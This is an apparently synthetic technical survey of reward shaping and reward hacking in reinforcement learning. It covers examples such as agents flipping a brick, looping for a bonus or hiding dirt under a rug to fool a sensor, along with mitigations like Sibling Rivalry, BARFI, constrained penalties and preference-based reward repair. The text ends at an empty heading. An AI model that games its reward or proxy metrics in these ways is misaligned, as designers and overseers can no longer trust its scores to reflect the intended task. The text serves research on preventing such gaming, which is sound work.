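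The program treated the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, on the assumption that only a gripping hand could lift it that high. While designing the reward, Popov and colleagues once measured this height from the wrong reference point, so flipping the brick earned the grasping reward.

With the weights in the table, a finished stack would still have earned more reward per step than a flipped brick, so stacking may have been the best policy throughout. But an arm that gets the grasping reward by flipping the brick has no incentive to learn to grasp, and it cannot stack a brick that it cannot hold. Adjusting the weight would not have fixed this, because the problem was how grasping was measured.

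In another failed version, the arm held the brick and would not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose holding the brick pays w per step, the arm has to go k steps without pay to finish the stack, and n steps then remain at a reward of 1. Without discounting, stacking pays more only if

n > w(k + n).

With w = 0.5, the arm needs more than k steps left after stacking. With w = 0.9, it needs more than 9k, so even with a gap of ten steps, it must stack with over 90 of the 150 steps left. The final reward gives at most 0.5 for holding the brick.

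The arm learned to complete the task only when the reward included the distance terms. With just the fixed rewards for reaching, grasping and stacking, it learned to grasp but got no further. Policies trained with the full reward stacked the bricks from 95.5 per cent of 1,000 random starts.

Popov and colleagues also trained the arm without shaping. They started episodes at points along successful runs, and the arm learned to stack in a million steps with a reward only for the finished stack. This avoids the risk of a badly designed shaping term, but it needs a person or a trained policy that can already do the task.

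### When raising one reward lowers another

The calculation of λ ensures that the intended behaviour earns more reward than its rivals, but not that the new reward ranks those rivals sensibly. This matters when training stops early. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022, also circulated as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved limits on what a designer can achieve.

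Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under two rewards. The rewards are hackable over a set of policies if it contains two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from its own. Two rewards are unhackable over such a set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. For example, a reward and its potential-shaped version rank all policies identically.

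The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that rewards depend on the current situation and not on history. It assumes nothing about where each action leads.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of each pair's reward multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy uses that pair. If we plot policies by these visit counts, all those with the same return lie on a flat surface. If two rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces either cross or coincide with the returns increasing in opposite directions. Near any point where the surfaces meet, there is a region where one return is higher than at that point and the other is lower. An open set of policies fills the space around such a point, so some policy lies in that region.

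*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result differently, by looking at how returns change with the policy. Unless two returns always rise fastest in the same direction, some small change to a policy raises one and lowers the other.

The six-cell row illustrates the theorem by showing that a repair can make the right policy best and still rank other policies in the wrong order. If the intended reward is the original one without the bonus for entering cell 2, the direct walk is worth 2.187, every loop is worth 0 and stepping into cell 0 is worth −1. At λ = 0.25 the repaired reward has the right best policy, but it ranks stepping into cell 0, at −1, slightly above the loop between cells 2 and 3, at −1.05. The intended reward ranks them the other way round.

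A weight between 0.106 and 0.119 avoids any such reversal among the five behaviours in the table, but reversals remain when policies can choose at random. One such policy goes left or right from cell 1 with equal probability, and always goes right after that. Its intended return is 0.594, above the 0 of the loop between cells 2 and 3, but at λ = 0.11 its repaired return is 0.785, far below the loop's 2.484. No weight removes every reversal, because the three loops are equally good under the intended reward and never all equal under the repaired one.

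At both weights the best policy walks to cell 5, so the theorem does not imply that the repair has failed. Skalse and colleagues stress that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". But the theorem does mean that a rising score on the repaired reward does not prove that the agent is getting better at the task. If training took the agent from the half-and-half policy to the loop, its score would rise while its intended return fell.

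How much harm a reversal can do depends on the weight. At λ = 0.11, the loop scores only 0.086 less than the direct walk, so an agent that falls just short of the best score may be looping forever. At λ = 0.25, any policy whose repaired return is within ε of the best has an intended return within 1.15ε of the best. The factor of 1.15 comes from comparing how much each wrong move reduces the return under the two rewards if the agent then walks straight to the goal. The worst case is stepping into cell 0, which reduces the intended return by 3.187 and the repaired return by 2.785. For an agent that learns imperfectly, λ = 0.25 is therefore the safer choice, even though λ = 0.11 ranks the five behaviours correctly.

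Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only good policies, or only those that hardly ever choose at random, because both sets contain an open set. But reversals among good policies can be small, as the bound for λ = 0.25 shows.

The theorem does not apply to finite sets of policies, where every reward has a useful second reward that is unhackable with respect to it. The second reward ties some policies that the first ranks differently, or ranks some that the first ties, but never reverses the first reward's ranking of two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that Skalse and colleagues omitted from this result, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can only match the first reward's ranking, reverse it or rate both policies the same, and none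 of these gives the designer anything new.

A designer may not have found a suitable reward even if one exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen never reverses the owner's preferences. But a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic reverses one of them, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together.

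The result for finite sets helps a designer choose among a dozen saved policies, since they can check every pair. It is less useful during training, when most algorithms adjust action probabilities in small steps and so search through an open set. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the available policies or how hard the agent optimises. They also recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before using it.

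*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy that the designer already has, and it is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. Reversals among poor policies don't count under this definition. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on the reference. In the six-cell row, the endless loop has an intended return of 0, which is worse than the half-and-half policy's 0.594 but better than the −0.37 of an agent that moves at random.

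## Keeping a distance term from trapping or misleading the learner

If the distance term's weight is in the right range, the intended policy scores highest, but the agent still has to find it. Most algorithms improve a policy through small changes, so they can get stuck at a local optimum, where no small change helps even though a very different policy would score higher. Distance terms often create local optima. Researchers have tried to remove these optima by changing what the term measures during training, controlling its weight, or replacing it with a limit on behaviour. Most of these methods assume the existing reward is correct, so they can keep a bad distance term from undermining it but cannot fix a misspecified reward.

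### A correct goal with a trap on the way

Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, studied tasks in which the agent succeeds if it finishes within a small distance δ of a goal g. The sparse reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, paid once at the end of the episode. The obvious distance term replaces the 0 with a penalty, so that an episode ending in state s earns

- 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ
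- −d(s, g) otherwise.

Success still earns more than any failure, so the global optimum is right. To show what can go wrong, Trott and colleagues put an agent on a bent circular track, gave it five steps per episode, and penalized its straight-line distance to the goal. The agent soon reached a point closer to the goal than the stretches of track on either side. Ending slightly to either side of that point earned less, so training settled on it and the agent never went round to the goal.

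The wall between the agent and its goal in the earlier grid example has the same effect. An episode that ends at the wall earns −2, while one that ends four cells up, partway around the wall, earns −4.47. The algorithm therefore makes attempts to go around the wall rarer, usually long before any episode gets all the way around. Step distance would not create this trap, but the designer may not have it.

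A distance term can also trap an agent when there are no obstacles. In another of their tasks, the agent moved around a grid of 13 by 13 pixels, switching pixels on and off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels, and the agent never had to increase it to reach the goal. But an untrained agent switches pixels more or less at random, which usually makes the picture worse, so the agent learned to stop switching them and then could not discover which ones to switch. Agents trained in the same way to build structures in Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

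### Two attempts that repel each other

A designer who knows where the trap is can name it as an "anti-goal", a place to avoid. If a is the anti-goal, a failed episode earns

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, a)).

The agent now earns more reward by ending close to the goal and far from the anti-goal, and the cap at 0 keeps the reward for any failure below the reward for success. The agent on the circular track quickly learned to reach the goal with an anti-goal at the trap.

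Designers rarely know where the traps are, so Trott and colleagues developed Sibling Rivalry, a method that repeats four steps to estimate the traps' positions from the agent's behaviour.

1. Run the current policy twice from the same start and with the same goal.
2. Treat the final state of each run as the anti-goal of the other, and recalculate both rewards with the formula above. A run that reached the goal still earns 1.
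3. Keep the run that ended further from the goal. Keep the closer run only if it reached the goal or if the two final states are within a chosen distance ε of each other.
4. Update the policy using the runs that were kept.

For example, in the grid with the wall, suppose every run ends either at the wall or four cells above it, so the distance between the two final states is 4.

| Where the two runs end | Reward for ending at the wall | Reward for ending higher up |
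|---|---|---|
| Both at the wall | −2 | none |
| One in each place | 0 | −0.47 |
| Both higher up | none | −4.47 |

If 90 per cent of runs end at the wall, a run that ends there earns −1.8 on average, while one that ends higher up earns −0.87. Ending at the wall is worse because so many other runs do the same, and it becomes better again only when the wall's share falls below about 75 per cent. The policy therefore no longer settles there completely.

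These averages include every run. In a mixed pair, the run at the wall still gets the higher reward, because the formula adds the same distance of 4 to both rewards. Step 3 removes this advantage if ε is less than 4, because the algorithm then discards the run at the wall and learns only from the other one. It therefore learns from runs that end at the wall only when both runs in a pair end there, and each of those runs gets a reward of −2.

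Once the agent reaches the goal every time, every run earns a reward of 1 and the anti-goals have no effect, leaving only the original sparse reward.

Trott and colleagues compared the method with plain distance reward and with two ways of learning from the sparse reward, hindsight experience replay and curiosity. Hindsight experience replay relabels a failed run as if the place it reached had been the goal. The curiosity method rewards the agent for events that a model did not predict. The researchers trained each agent five times in two mazes. In one, the agent was a point that received its own coordinates and the goal's but no information about the walls. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot had to get from one end of a U-shaped corridor to the other.

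| Method | Runs that found the goal, point maze | Runs that found the goal, robot maze |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distance reward | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hindsight experience replay | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5, with low success rates |
| Curiosity | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sibling Rivalry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five runs is a small sample, but luck is an unlikely explanation for none succeeding in one condition and all succeeding in the other when both used the same distance measure. The advantage over hindsight replay is less general, since hindsight replay also learned the pixel task quickly.

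### Whether anti-goals create new traps

Hlynsson and Wiskott object that adding anti-goals could introduce more local optima without guaranteeing that the agent ever solves the original problem. They are right about a fixed anti-goal. Suppose the agent's side of the wall is a corridor that continues past the opening and ends ten cells above the start. With a fixed anti-goal at the start, finishing at the far end earns −10.2 + 10 = −0.2, more than finishing anywhere else in the corridor, so the agent would escape one local optimum and settle in another.

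Trott and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed anti-goal "may be self-defeating", so the anti-goals in Sibling Rivalry move. If runs start to collect at the far end of the corridor, their siblings end there too, and the reward for finishing there falls from −0.2 to −10.2. This keeps the policy from getting stuck at any single dead end for long.

This addresses any particular trap, but it does not prove that the agent will find the way out. A policy could in principle drift between two dead ends without entering the opening, and the researchers present their formal account of the method as a hypothesis about learning. The method's success also depends on ε. In the 10-by-10-unit point maze, the researchers tried every whole number from 0 to 10. Low values discarded so many of the closer runs that the agent made slow progress towards the goal, while high values kept so many that it got stuck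 in the corridor along the top, as it did with plain distance reward.

They also tested U-shaped corridors of different lengths. In the longest, almost every position scored worse than the trap, and the agent succeeded only with a carefully chosen ε. The range of workable values shrank as the distance measure became more misleading. A designer who uses the method no longer has to locate the traps, but still has to tune ε.

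Sibling Rivalry also relies on a correct test of success. If the designer has set the wrong goal, or set δ so large that the agent counts as successful on the wrong side of a thin wall, the method will make the agent do the wrong thing more reliably.

### Fading the term out

A simpler precaution is to reduce the weight of the distance term as training proceeds. Hlynsson and Wiskott multiplied theirs by

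(H − I)/H,

where I is the number of episodes so far and H is the number after which shaping stops. With H = 1,000, the weight is 0.9 after 100 episodes and 0 after 1,000. They reasoned that an agent needs to learn the general direction of the goal early on, and that the task's own reward can guide it precisely later.

*PhysEDA* (2026), which describes a learning method for electronic design, uses a cosine curve instead. The weight on the distance term falls from 1 to 0 over 200 passes of training, slowly at first, faster in the middle and slowly again at the end. After a quarter of the training, the weight on a standard cosine curve is still about 0.85, compared with 0.75 on a straight line. The distance term is potential-based, but training is finite, so a strong term early on can still steer the agent towards states that score well on the potential but not on the simulator's own reward.

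Fading can weaken the guarantee of a potential-based term. Bahrpeyma points out that multiplying the whole term by a changing weight w breaks the cancellation on which the guarantee rests. When the agent arrives in a state, it receives the state's potential multiplied by the current weight, but when it leaves, it pays back the potential multiplied by a lower one. The safe form is Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials, with the weight included in the potential:

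F = γwₜ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₜΦ(s).

When the potential is minus the distance, the remainder in the unsafe form is a distance penalty whose strength equals the fall in the weight at each step. In the six-cell row, this penalty changes the best policy only if it reaches 0.106, so the weight would have to fall by that much at every step. A schedule that lowers the weight over thousands of steps leaves a much smaller remainder, and one that changes the weight only between episodes leaves none within an episode.

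The length of the schedule is harder to choose. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) studied a similar problem in language-model agents, where the faded signal was guidance from a smaller teacher model. A linear schedule of length 20 did about as well on average as a method that adjusted the weight to the student's progress. But the researchers had to try several lengths to find this one, and it did not work consistently across tasks.

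*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots with a basic task reward first and adds other terms later. It warns that a sudden switch can shift the agent's value estimates so much that the policy becomes unstable, while a very slow one wastes computation. The same concern applies to removing a distance term.

Fading out a bad distance term removes it from the reward, but its effect on the policy may remain. If an agent has learned to stop at the wall, everything it tries nearby earns 0 once the distance penalty is gone, so it still has no incentive to leave.

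A distance term that corrects a wrong reward has to stay in place, because fading it out brings the original fault back. Suppose the designer of the six-cell row starts with the distance penalty of 0.25 that made the direct walk best, and reduces it linearly to zero over 1,000 episodes. After about 577 episodes the penalty drops below 0.106, and looping through cell 2 is again the best policy. An agent that has stopped exploring by then may keep walking to the goal because it never tries the loop, but the designer cannot count on that.

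### Letting the original reward adjust the term

A schedule reduces the term's weight whether or not the term is helping. Two-level optimisation adjusts the weight according to its effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained the agent on

r + z(s, a) × f(s, a),

where r is the original reward, f is the shaping term and z is a weight that can differ for every state and action. An inner loop improves the policy on this sum. An outer loop then changes z to increase the return on r alone, and the two loops alternate.

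The outer loop has to estimate how a different weight would have changed the policy. Hu and colleagues propose three methods for this. One uses the latest policy update, in which a higher weight on a positive shaping reward would have made the actions leading to it more likely. The method raises the weight if those actions also bring a high return on r and lowers it if they bring a low return. Another method also traces the effect through earlier updates, and the third gives the policy the weights as an input so that its actions depend on them directly.

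The tests used CartPole, a pole-balancing task with episodes of up to 200 steps and an original reward of −1 when the pole falls. A helpful shaping term added a reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction that straightens the pole. When the agent could choose any strength of push, the two methods that traced policy updates raised the term's average weight from 1 to 1.5 and 1.8.

The researchers then reversed the hint, subtracting 0.1 whenever the pole's lean decreased. Agents that added this term directly to the reward performed poorly throughout. The two methods that traced policy updates kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result without shaping. Their weights on the term had become negative, which turned the penalty for straightening the pole into a reward.

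In both tests, learning was faster with a single weight for the whole task than with any of the three methods, because the hint was either good everywhere or bad everywhere. Separate weights were better only when the hint was right for a pole leaning one way and wrong for the other. A distance term can also be right in some places and wrong in others, since straight-line distance is a good guide in open space but a bad one beside a wall. But for a designer who doubts the term as a whole, a single adjustable weight is the better first choice.

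Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, let the outer loop adjust more of the reward. Their agent learns from

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) × r + φ₃(s) × f,

in which φ₁ is an entirely new reward and φ₂ and φ₃ are weights for the original reward and the designer's hint. The outer loop also chooses the discount factor used in the inner loop, with a preference for low values. An agent with a low discount factor hardly looks ahead, so it can do well on the original task only if the learned reward tells it at once which actions are good.

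A method called BARFI starts from the policy that the inner loop settles on, where no small change to the policy improves its return on the learned reward. If the reward changes slightly, the policy has to shift until this is true again, and BARFI calculates the size of that shift. It therefore doesn't need to store every update that led to the policy, which would take a lot of memory in long training runs.

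One test resembles the six-cell row. An agent in a grid receives 100 for reaching the goal in a corner, and a misleading hint adds 50 each time the agent enters the central cell. With γ = 0.9, entering the centre on every second move is worth 50/(1 − 0.81), or about 263, so doing this is better than going to the goal. BARFI learned a weight for the hint that penalised entering the centre, and the agent went to the goal.

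Gupta and colleagues also tried good and bad hints on CartPole, here with a maximum score of 500, and on MountainCar, where a score of 1 is close to the best possible. They compared BARFI with adding the hint directly and with adding the difference between successive hints.

| Hint | BARFI | Added directly | Added as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, copy a good policy | 487 | 499 | 9 |
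| CartPole, copy a bad policy | 476 | 9 | 500 |
| MountainCar, copy a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| MountainCar, go fast | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

BARFI performed slightly worse than direct addition when the CartPole hint was good and far better when it was bad. A designer who does not know whether their hint is good should find the small loss in performance worth accepting.

The hints in the last column depended on the agent's actions, and Ng and colleagues' theorem covers only potentials that depend on the state, so the column is not strong evidence against potential-based shaping. If the hint for every good action is b, the difference between two successive hints is γb − b, which is negative, so the agent lost reward for continuing to act well. A potential based on distance does not have this fault.

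Some algorithms improve the policy directly from the returns of complete episodes. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for these algorithms, a term based on a proper potential leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates noisier. A designer who uses such an algorithm should not expect the potential to lead the agent out of a trap.

Two-level methods take a lot of computation because they add a second optimisation problem. Bahrpeyma adds that when the outer loop judges a term by comparing training runs, chance differences between runs can hide the term's effect. None of the additive methods he reviewed both tunes the term by measured return and guarantees that the best policy stays exactly the same, although the theory does not rule out doing both.

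These methods also depend on which reward the designer labels as the original. In the grid, the researchers set the reward of 100 as BARFI's objective and the reward of 50 as only a hint. The designer of the six-cell row could likewise label the reward at cell 2 as a hint. The outer loop would then compare 2.187 for the direct walk with 0 for the looping path, and learn to ignore the reward at cell 2.

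If the original reward still includes the reward at cell 2, the walk scores 3.187 and the loop scores 5.263. If a distance penalty with an adjustable weight were added, the outer optimization loop would reduce the weight until the agent looped again. Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified when adding it changes which policy is best for the original reward, so their definition doesn't cover faults in the original reward itself. Their method can still help with a faulty reward if the designer can separate the goal from the hints.

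### Limits in place of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The designer defines a cost, and the agent maximises its reward while keeping the cost below a chosen limit. A common training method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, raising λ when the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below.

In the six-cell row, the cost could be the discounted sum of distances to cell 5, which is 5.61 for the direct walk and 25.26 for the loop between cells 2 and 3. A limit of 10 prevents the agent from looping in every episode. But if the limit applies to the average over episodes, the agent can loop in 22 per cent of them and walk directly to the goal in the rest. This meets the limit and gives an average return of 3.65, compared with 3.187 for always walking directly.

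A limit on average distance also fails where no weight on the distance term works, as in a row of 15 cells. Walking directly in that row returns 1.85 with a total distance of 55.4. An agent that loops in 48 per cent of episodes and steps into cell 0 in the rest has the same total distance on average but a higher return, 2.01.

A strict limit on the loophole itself works better. If the agent may enter cell 2 only once per episode, and can tell whether it has already done so, the only reward left after that is at the end of the row. Walking straight there is then the best policy for a row of any length. The designer has to know about the loophole to write this rule, and could instead delete the reward at cell 2. In a task where the reward comes from a sensor, however, deleting the faulty part may not be possible.

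Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a penalty of this kind. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can vacuum up one load of dirt at a time and empty it into a bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that do not look dirty to a cheap sensor, while the true reward counts only loads delivered to the bin. The robot can therefore raise the proxy without cleaning, either by covering dirt or by vacuuming it up and never emptying the load.

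The first agent's reward was based on changes in the sensor's count and a potential-based term for the distance to the next piece of dirt or the bin. The second agent had the same reward, but lost 2 each time it used the rug and 2 if it ended an episode still carrying dirt. For the second agent, covering a dirty cell with the rug therefore gained 1 from the sensor and lost 2 from the penalty.

| Result of the final policy | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
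|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 23 | 23 |
| True reward, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Uses of the rug | 2 | 0 |

The sensor could not distinguish between the two agents, although only one had cleaned anything. Because the distance term was potential-based, it could not have made actually cleaning the best policy.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The second agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. This suggests the demonstrations mattered a great deal, but Osei did not test the penalty without them. The experiment also used only one room layout.

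The penalty has a clear theoretical basis. By the end of an episode, each piece of dirt that has disappeared from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still on board. Summed over the episode, without discounting, this gives

increase in the sensor's count = loads delivered + cost,

where the cost is 1 for each covered cell and 1 for an undelivered load. Subtracting the cost once from the sensor's count would therefore recover the true reward exactly. If a program enforced a strict limit of K on the cost, the number of loads delivered could never fall more than K below the increase in the count. Osei derived this guarantee but trained the agent with the fixed penalty, which does not provide it.

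Some of the reported figures do not match the description of the experiment. According to the text, the second agent never abandoned dirt, but its recorded cost was 1 and it never used the rug, so it must have ended still carrying a load. The first agent's proxy reward of 23 implies that three cells had stopped looking dirty, but its tally accounts for only two. These discrepancies do not affect the algebra, but they weaken the claim that the trained agents' results confirmed it.

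Singha (2026) argues in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that constrained methods do not address misspecified rewards, because an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit the reward. This is true of a constraint written for another purpose, such as limiting collisions. But the cleaning penalty supplies what the sensor's reward left out, so it can repair a wrong reward where a fade-out schedule or an outer loop cannot. It works only for the two tricks it was written for, so if the robot found a third way to hide dirt from the sensor, the penalty would stay at zero and the proxy reward would rise as before.

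## Learning the correction from human preferences

Osei's cleaning penalty worked only against tricks he had thought of in advance. People who cannot list every trick can often still watch two recordings and say which behaviour is better. Several methods use such judgements to learn a correction term g, starting from the equation

intended reward = proxy reward + g.

Some g always satisfies this equation, because g is the difference between the two rewards. Learning g makes sense when it is simpler than the intended reward. In the six-cell row, g is −1 for entering cell 2 and zero for every other move, so a learner that starts from the proxy has only one number to find. Without the proxy, it would also have to learn that cell 5 is good and cell 0 is bad.

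### Turning judgements into numbers

Preference learning fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of runs. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that VLM-PBRS applied to pairs of images, with the returns G_A and G_B of two runs in place of the images' scores. The chance that a judge prefers run A is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(G_A − G_B))).

Training adjusts g to minimise −log P for the preferred run, the same loss as in VLM-PBRS. Suppose judges compare the direct walk to cell 5 with the endless loop between cells 1 and 2, and the learner may change only the reward for entering cell 2.

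| Correction for entering cell 2 | Return of the walk | Return of the loop | Predicted chance of preferring the walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.187 | 5.263 | 11% |
| −0.487 | 2.700 | 2.700 | 50% |
| −1 | 2.187 | 0 | 90% |
| −2 | 1.187 | −5.263 | 99.8% |

If judges choose the walk nine times out of ten, the best-fitting correction is almost exactly −1, which is the right value. If they choose it every time, the loss keeps falling as the correction becomes more negative, so the method needs another rule to keep g small.

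The judgements also don't determine which event's reward to correct. If the learner could change the reward at cell 5 instead, raising it from 3 to about 8.9 would fit the nine-in-ten preference equally well.

### Adding a learned residual to a robot's reward

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) keep a prior reward fixed and train a neural network to add g, which they call the "residual". Their simplest prior is a hand-written distance term, the negative sum of the distance from the robot's hand to the object and the distance from the object to its target. They also tried priors written by GPT-5 and priors inferred from recorded demonstrations.

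The agent trains on the sum of the prior and the residual. In the arm tasks, a judge compares 50 pairs of 50-step segments every 5,000 steps. The algorithm then retrains the residual and recalculates the rewards of all stored experience. In most experiments, the judge was a program with access to the benchmark's true reward.

The residual network takes the state, the action and the prior's value as inputs and outputs a value between −1 and 1. This keeps g small but also limits the errors it can correct, so the researchers rescale any prior whose values vary too widely. Rescaling does not help with a large, rare error. A mistaken bonus of 50 that occurs once in 10,000 steps has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so even after rescaling it is far too large for the residual to cancel.

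Keeping the prior fixed avoids a problem that arises when the same reward network is trained first on demonstrations and then on preferences. On a button-pressing task, such a network almost stopped changing when the training objective switched, so the agent's success rate stalled at 20 per cent. With the same demonstration reward as a fixed prior, the agent reached 100 per cent.

Cao and colleagues compared their method mainly with PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from preferences. Agents with a residual learned faster on average, whichever of the three kinds of prior they used. Neither the prior nor the residual was enough on its own. On two arm tasks, agents trained on a prior alone never exceeded 60 per cent success, but agents whose prior contained only the distance from hand to object reached 100 per cent once the residual was added. The prior also reduced the number of judgements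 needed. With a tenth of the usual number, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60 per cent, while agents with hand-written or GPT-5 priors stayed at 85 per cent or more.

The researchers also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm. The prior for the two harder tasks was the distance from hand to object, which contains no information about the target.

| Task | Training steps | Success with PEBBLE | Success with prior and residual |
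|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a target | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
| Push a cube to a target | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The gain is large only on the hardest task, where an agent without a prior may rarely touch the cube. These results show that the policies work on a physical robot, but not that people's judgements can train them, since a program made all the comparisons.

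Some of the priors were misleading. When the researchers reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the object and the target, the agent still learned to press the button. The residual can learn to reverse such a prior because it receives the prior's value as an input. On a door-unlocking task, though, the agent with the reversed prior learned more slowly than PEBBLE. GPT-5's reward for a walking robot gave half the maximum reward for standing still at the right height. The residual first had to cancel part of this prior, so learning was slower than with a hand-written reward for staying upright.

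### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

Most of these priors were incomplete but guided the agent towards the task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* deals with proxies that lead a capable agent to do something quite different from the task. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, which can be as simple as a set of rules or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. PBRR repeats four steps.

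1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction, which starts at zero.
2. Record k runs of this policy and k runs of the reference policy.
3. Ask a judge to compare each of the policy's runs with each of the reference runs, which gives k² judgements.
4. Refit g to all the judgements collected so far.

Training finds behaviour that the current reward overvalues, and comparing that behaviour with the reference reveals the error. The researchers illustrate the advantage with a choice among n actions, where the proxy ranks the best action second, behind one that is worse than the reference action. A single comparison with the reference moves the top-ranked action down and solves the task. A method that compares random pairs needs n/2 comparisons on average before it tests the top-ranked action.

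### Lowering the reward of bad behaviour

PBRR chooses g to minimise the sum of three parts:

- the preference loss, −log P for the preferred run in each pair
- λ₁ × the average of g(A)² + g(B)², over pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly
- λ₂ × the average of g(preferred run)², over pairs that the original proxy ranks wrongly.

Here g(A) is the discounted sum of the corrections along run A. The first part fits the judgements, and the second discourages changes where the proxy was already right. The third penalizes changes to the return of the better run, which favours reversing a wrong ranking by lowering the return of the worse one. In the experiments, λ₁ and λ₂ were both 10 divided by the number of correctly ranked pairs, so both penalties weaken as that number grows.

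The researchers prefer lowering rewards to raising them because most known cases of reward hacking involve a proxy that gives too much reward. Raising rewards can also create new loopholes, as in the six-cell row. Suppose the judge prefers the direct walk to the loop between cells 1 and 2. The learner could raise the reward for stepping from cell 2 to cell 3, which happens in the walk but not in this loop. A rise of 2.31 makes the walk worth as much as the loop, about 5.27, but it also makes the loop between cells 2 and 3 worth 16.2, a worse loophole than the original.

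Alternatively, the learner could lower the reward for stepping back from cell 2 to cell 1. Lowering it by 0.44 is enough to make the walk worth more than the loop between cells 1 and 2. The agent then moves to the loop between cells 2 and 3, which is still worth 5.263, and the next round of judgements exposes that loop too. Lowering the reward for stepping back from cell 3 by 0.49 then makes the walk the best policy.

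### Four tests with simulated judges

The researchers tested PBRR on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks that Pan and colleagues had used, and on a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

| Task | What the proxy leads the agent to do | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Block the slip road to keep average speed high | Copied from a few runs of a model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Keep strict lockdowns when infections are low | Copied from real government strategies |
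| Glucose | Save money at the expense of the patient's health | Copied from a few runs of a standard controller |
| Tomatoes | Stand at a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes |

A program sampled all the judgements from the Bradley–Terry model, using the true reward. Each round used 361 judgements for traffic and tomatoes, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic.

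The experiments compared PBRR with Online-RLHF, which learns the whole reward from preferences, and with residual reward models. Other baselines penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy, using either the unchanged proxy reward or a reward learned by one of these two methods.

After two rounds, PBRR was well ahead of every baseline on three of the four tasks, but in traffic it only matched Online-RLHF. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies they started from.

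The main results came from three training runs per method, too few to rule out luck. The researchers therefore added six more runs for most of the methods, though these covered fewer rounds in every task except the tomato task. With nine runs, PBRR beat each baseline by a statistically significant margin in at least one round of every task except traffic. After PBRR had received its first judgements, no baseline significantly beat it on any task.

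The tomato task shows why the alternatives perform poorly. Online-RLHF learned to reward entering any cell with a tomato, so its agent stayed in one such cell, much as an agent in the six-cell row loops through cell 2. The residual reward model was trained only on comparisons between the agent's own runs, all of which headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way were preferred, so the model raised the reward in that area and the agent never explored the rest of the grid. When the researchers used PBRR with only the preference loss, it raised the reward along the reference policy's route, and the agent copied that route without looking for other tomatoes.

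PBRR tends to lower rewards, but it also worked when the proxy reward was too low. In the glucose task, the proxy penalises good treatment for its cost, so the correction has to raise some rewards. PBRR beat every baseline, and removing the third part of the loss reduced performance more than removing the second. In the tomato task, PBRR needed more judgements when the proxy wrongly penalised three of the nine tomatoes, but it still came close to the best possible result.

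The quality of the reference policy made surprisingly little difference. An untrained, random one worked about as well as the usual ones, perhaps because it visits a wide range of states. The proxy mattered much more. In the tomato task, PBRR failed to repair a proxy that was a random neural network. This fits the idea that g is easier to learn only when the proxy already contains something useful.

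A repaired reward can still fail when it is optimised further. The researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but glucose policies got worse with much more training. The judgements had covered only behaviour that policies could reach with shorter training. The researchers suggest training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which makes the amount of training part of the repaired objective.

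### What the theorems guarantee

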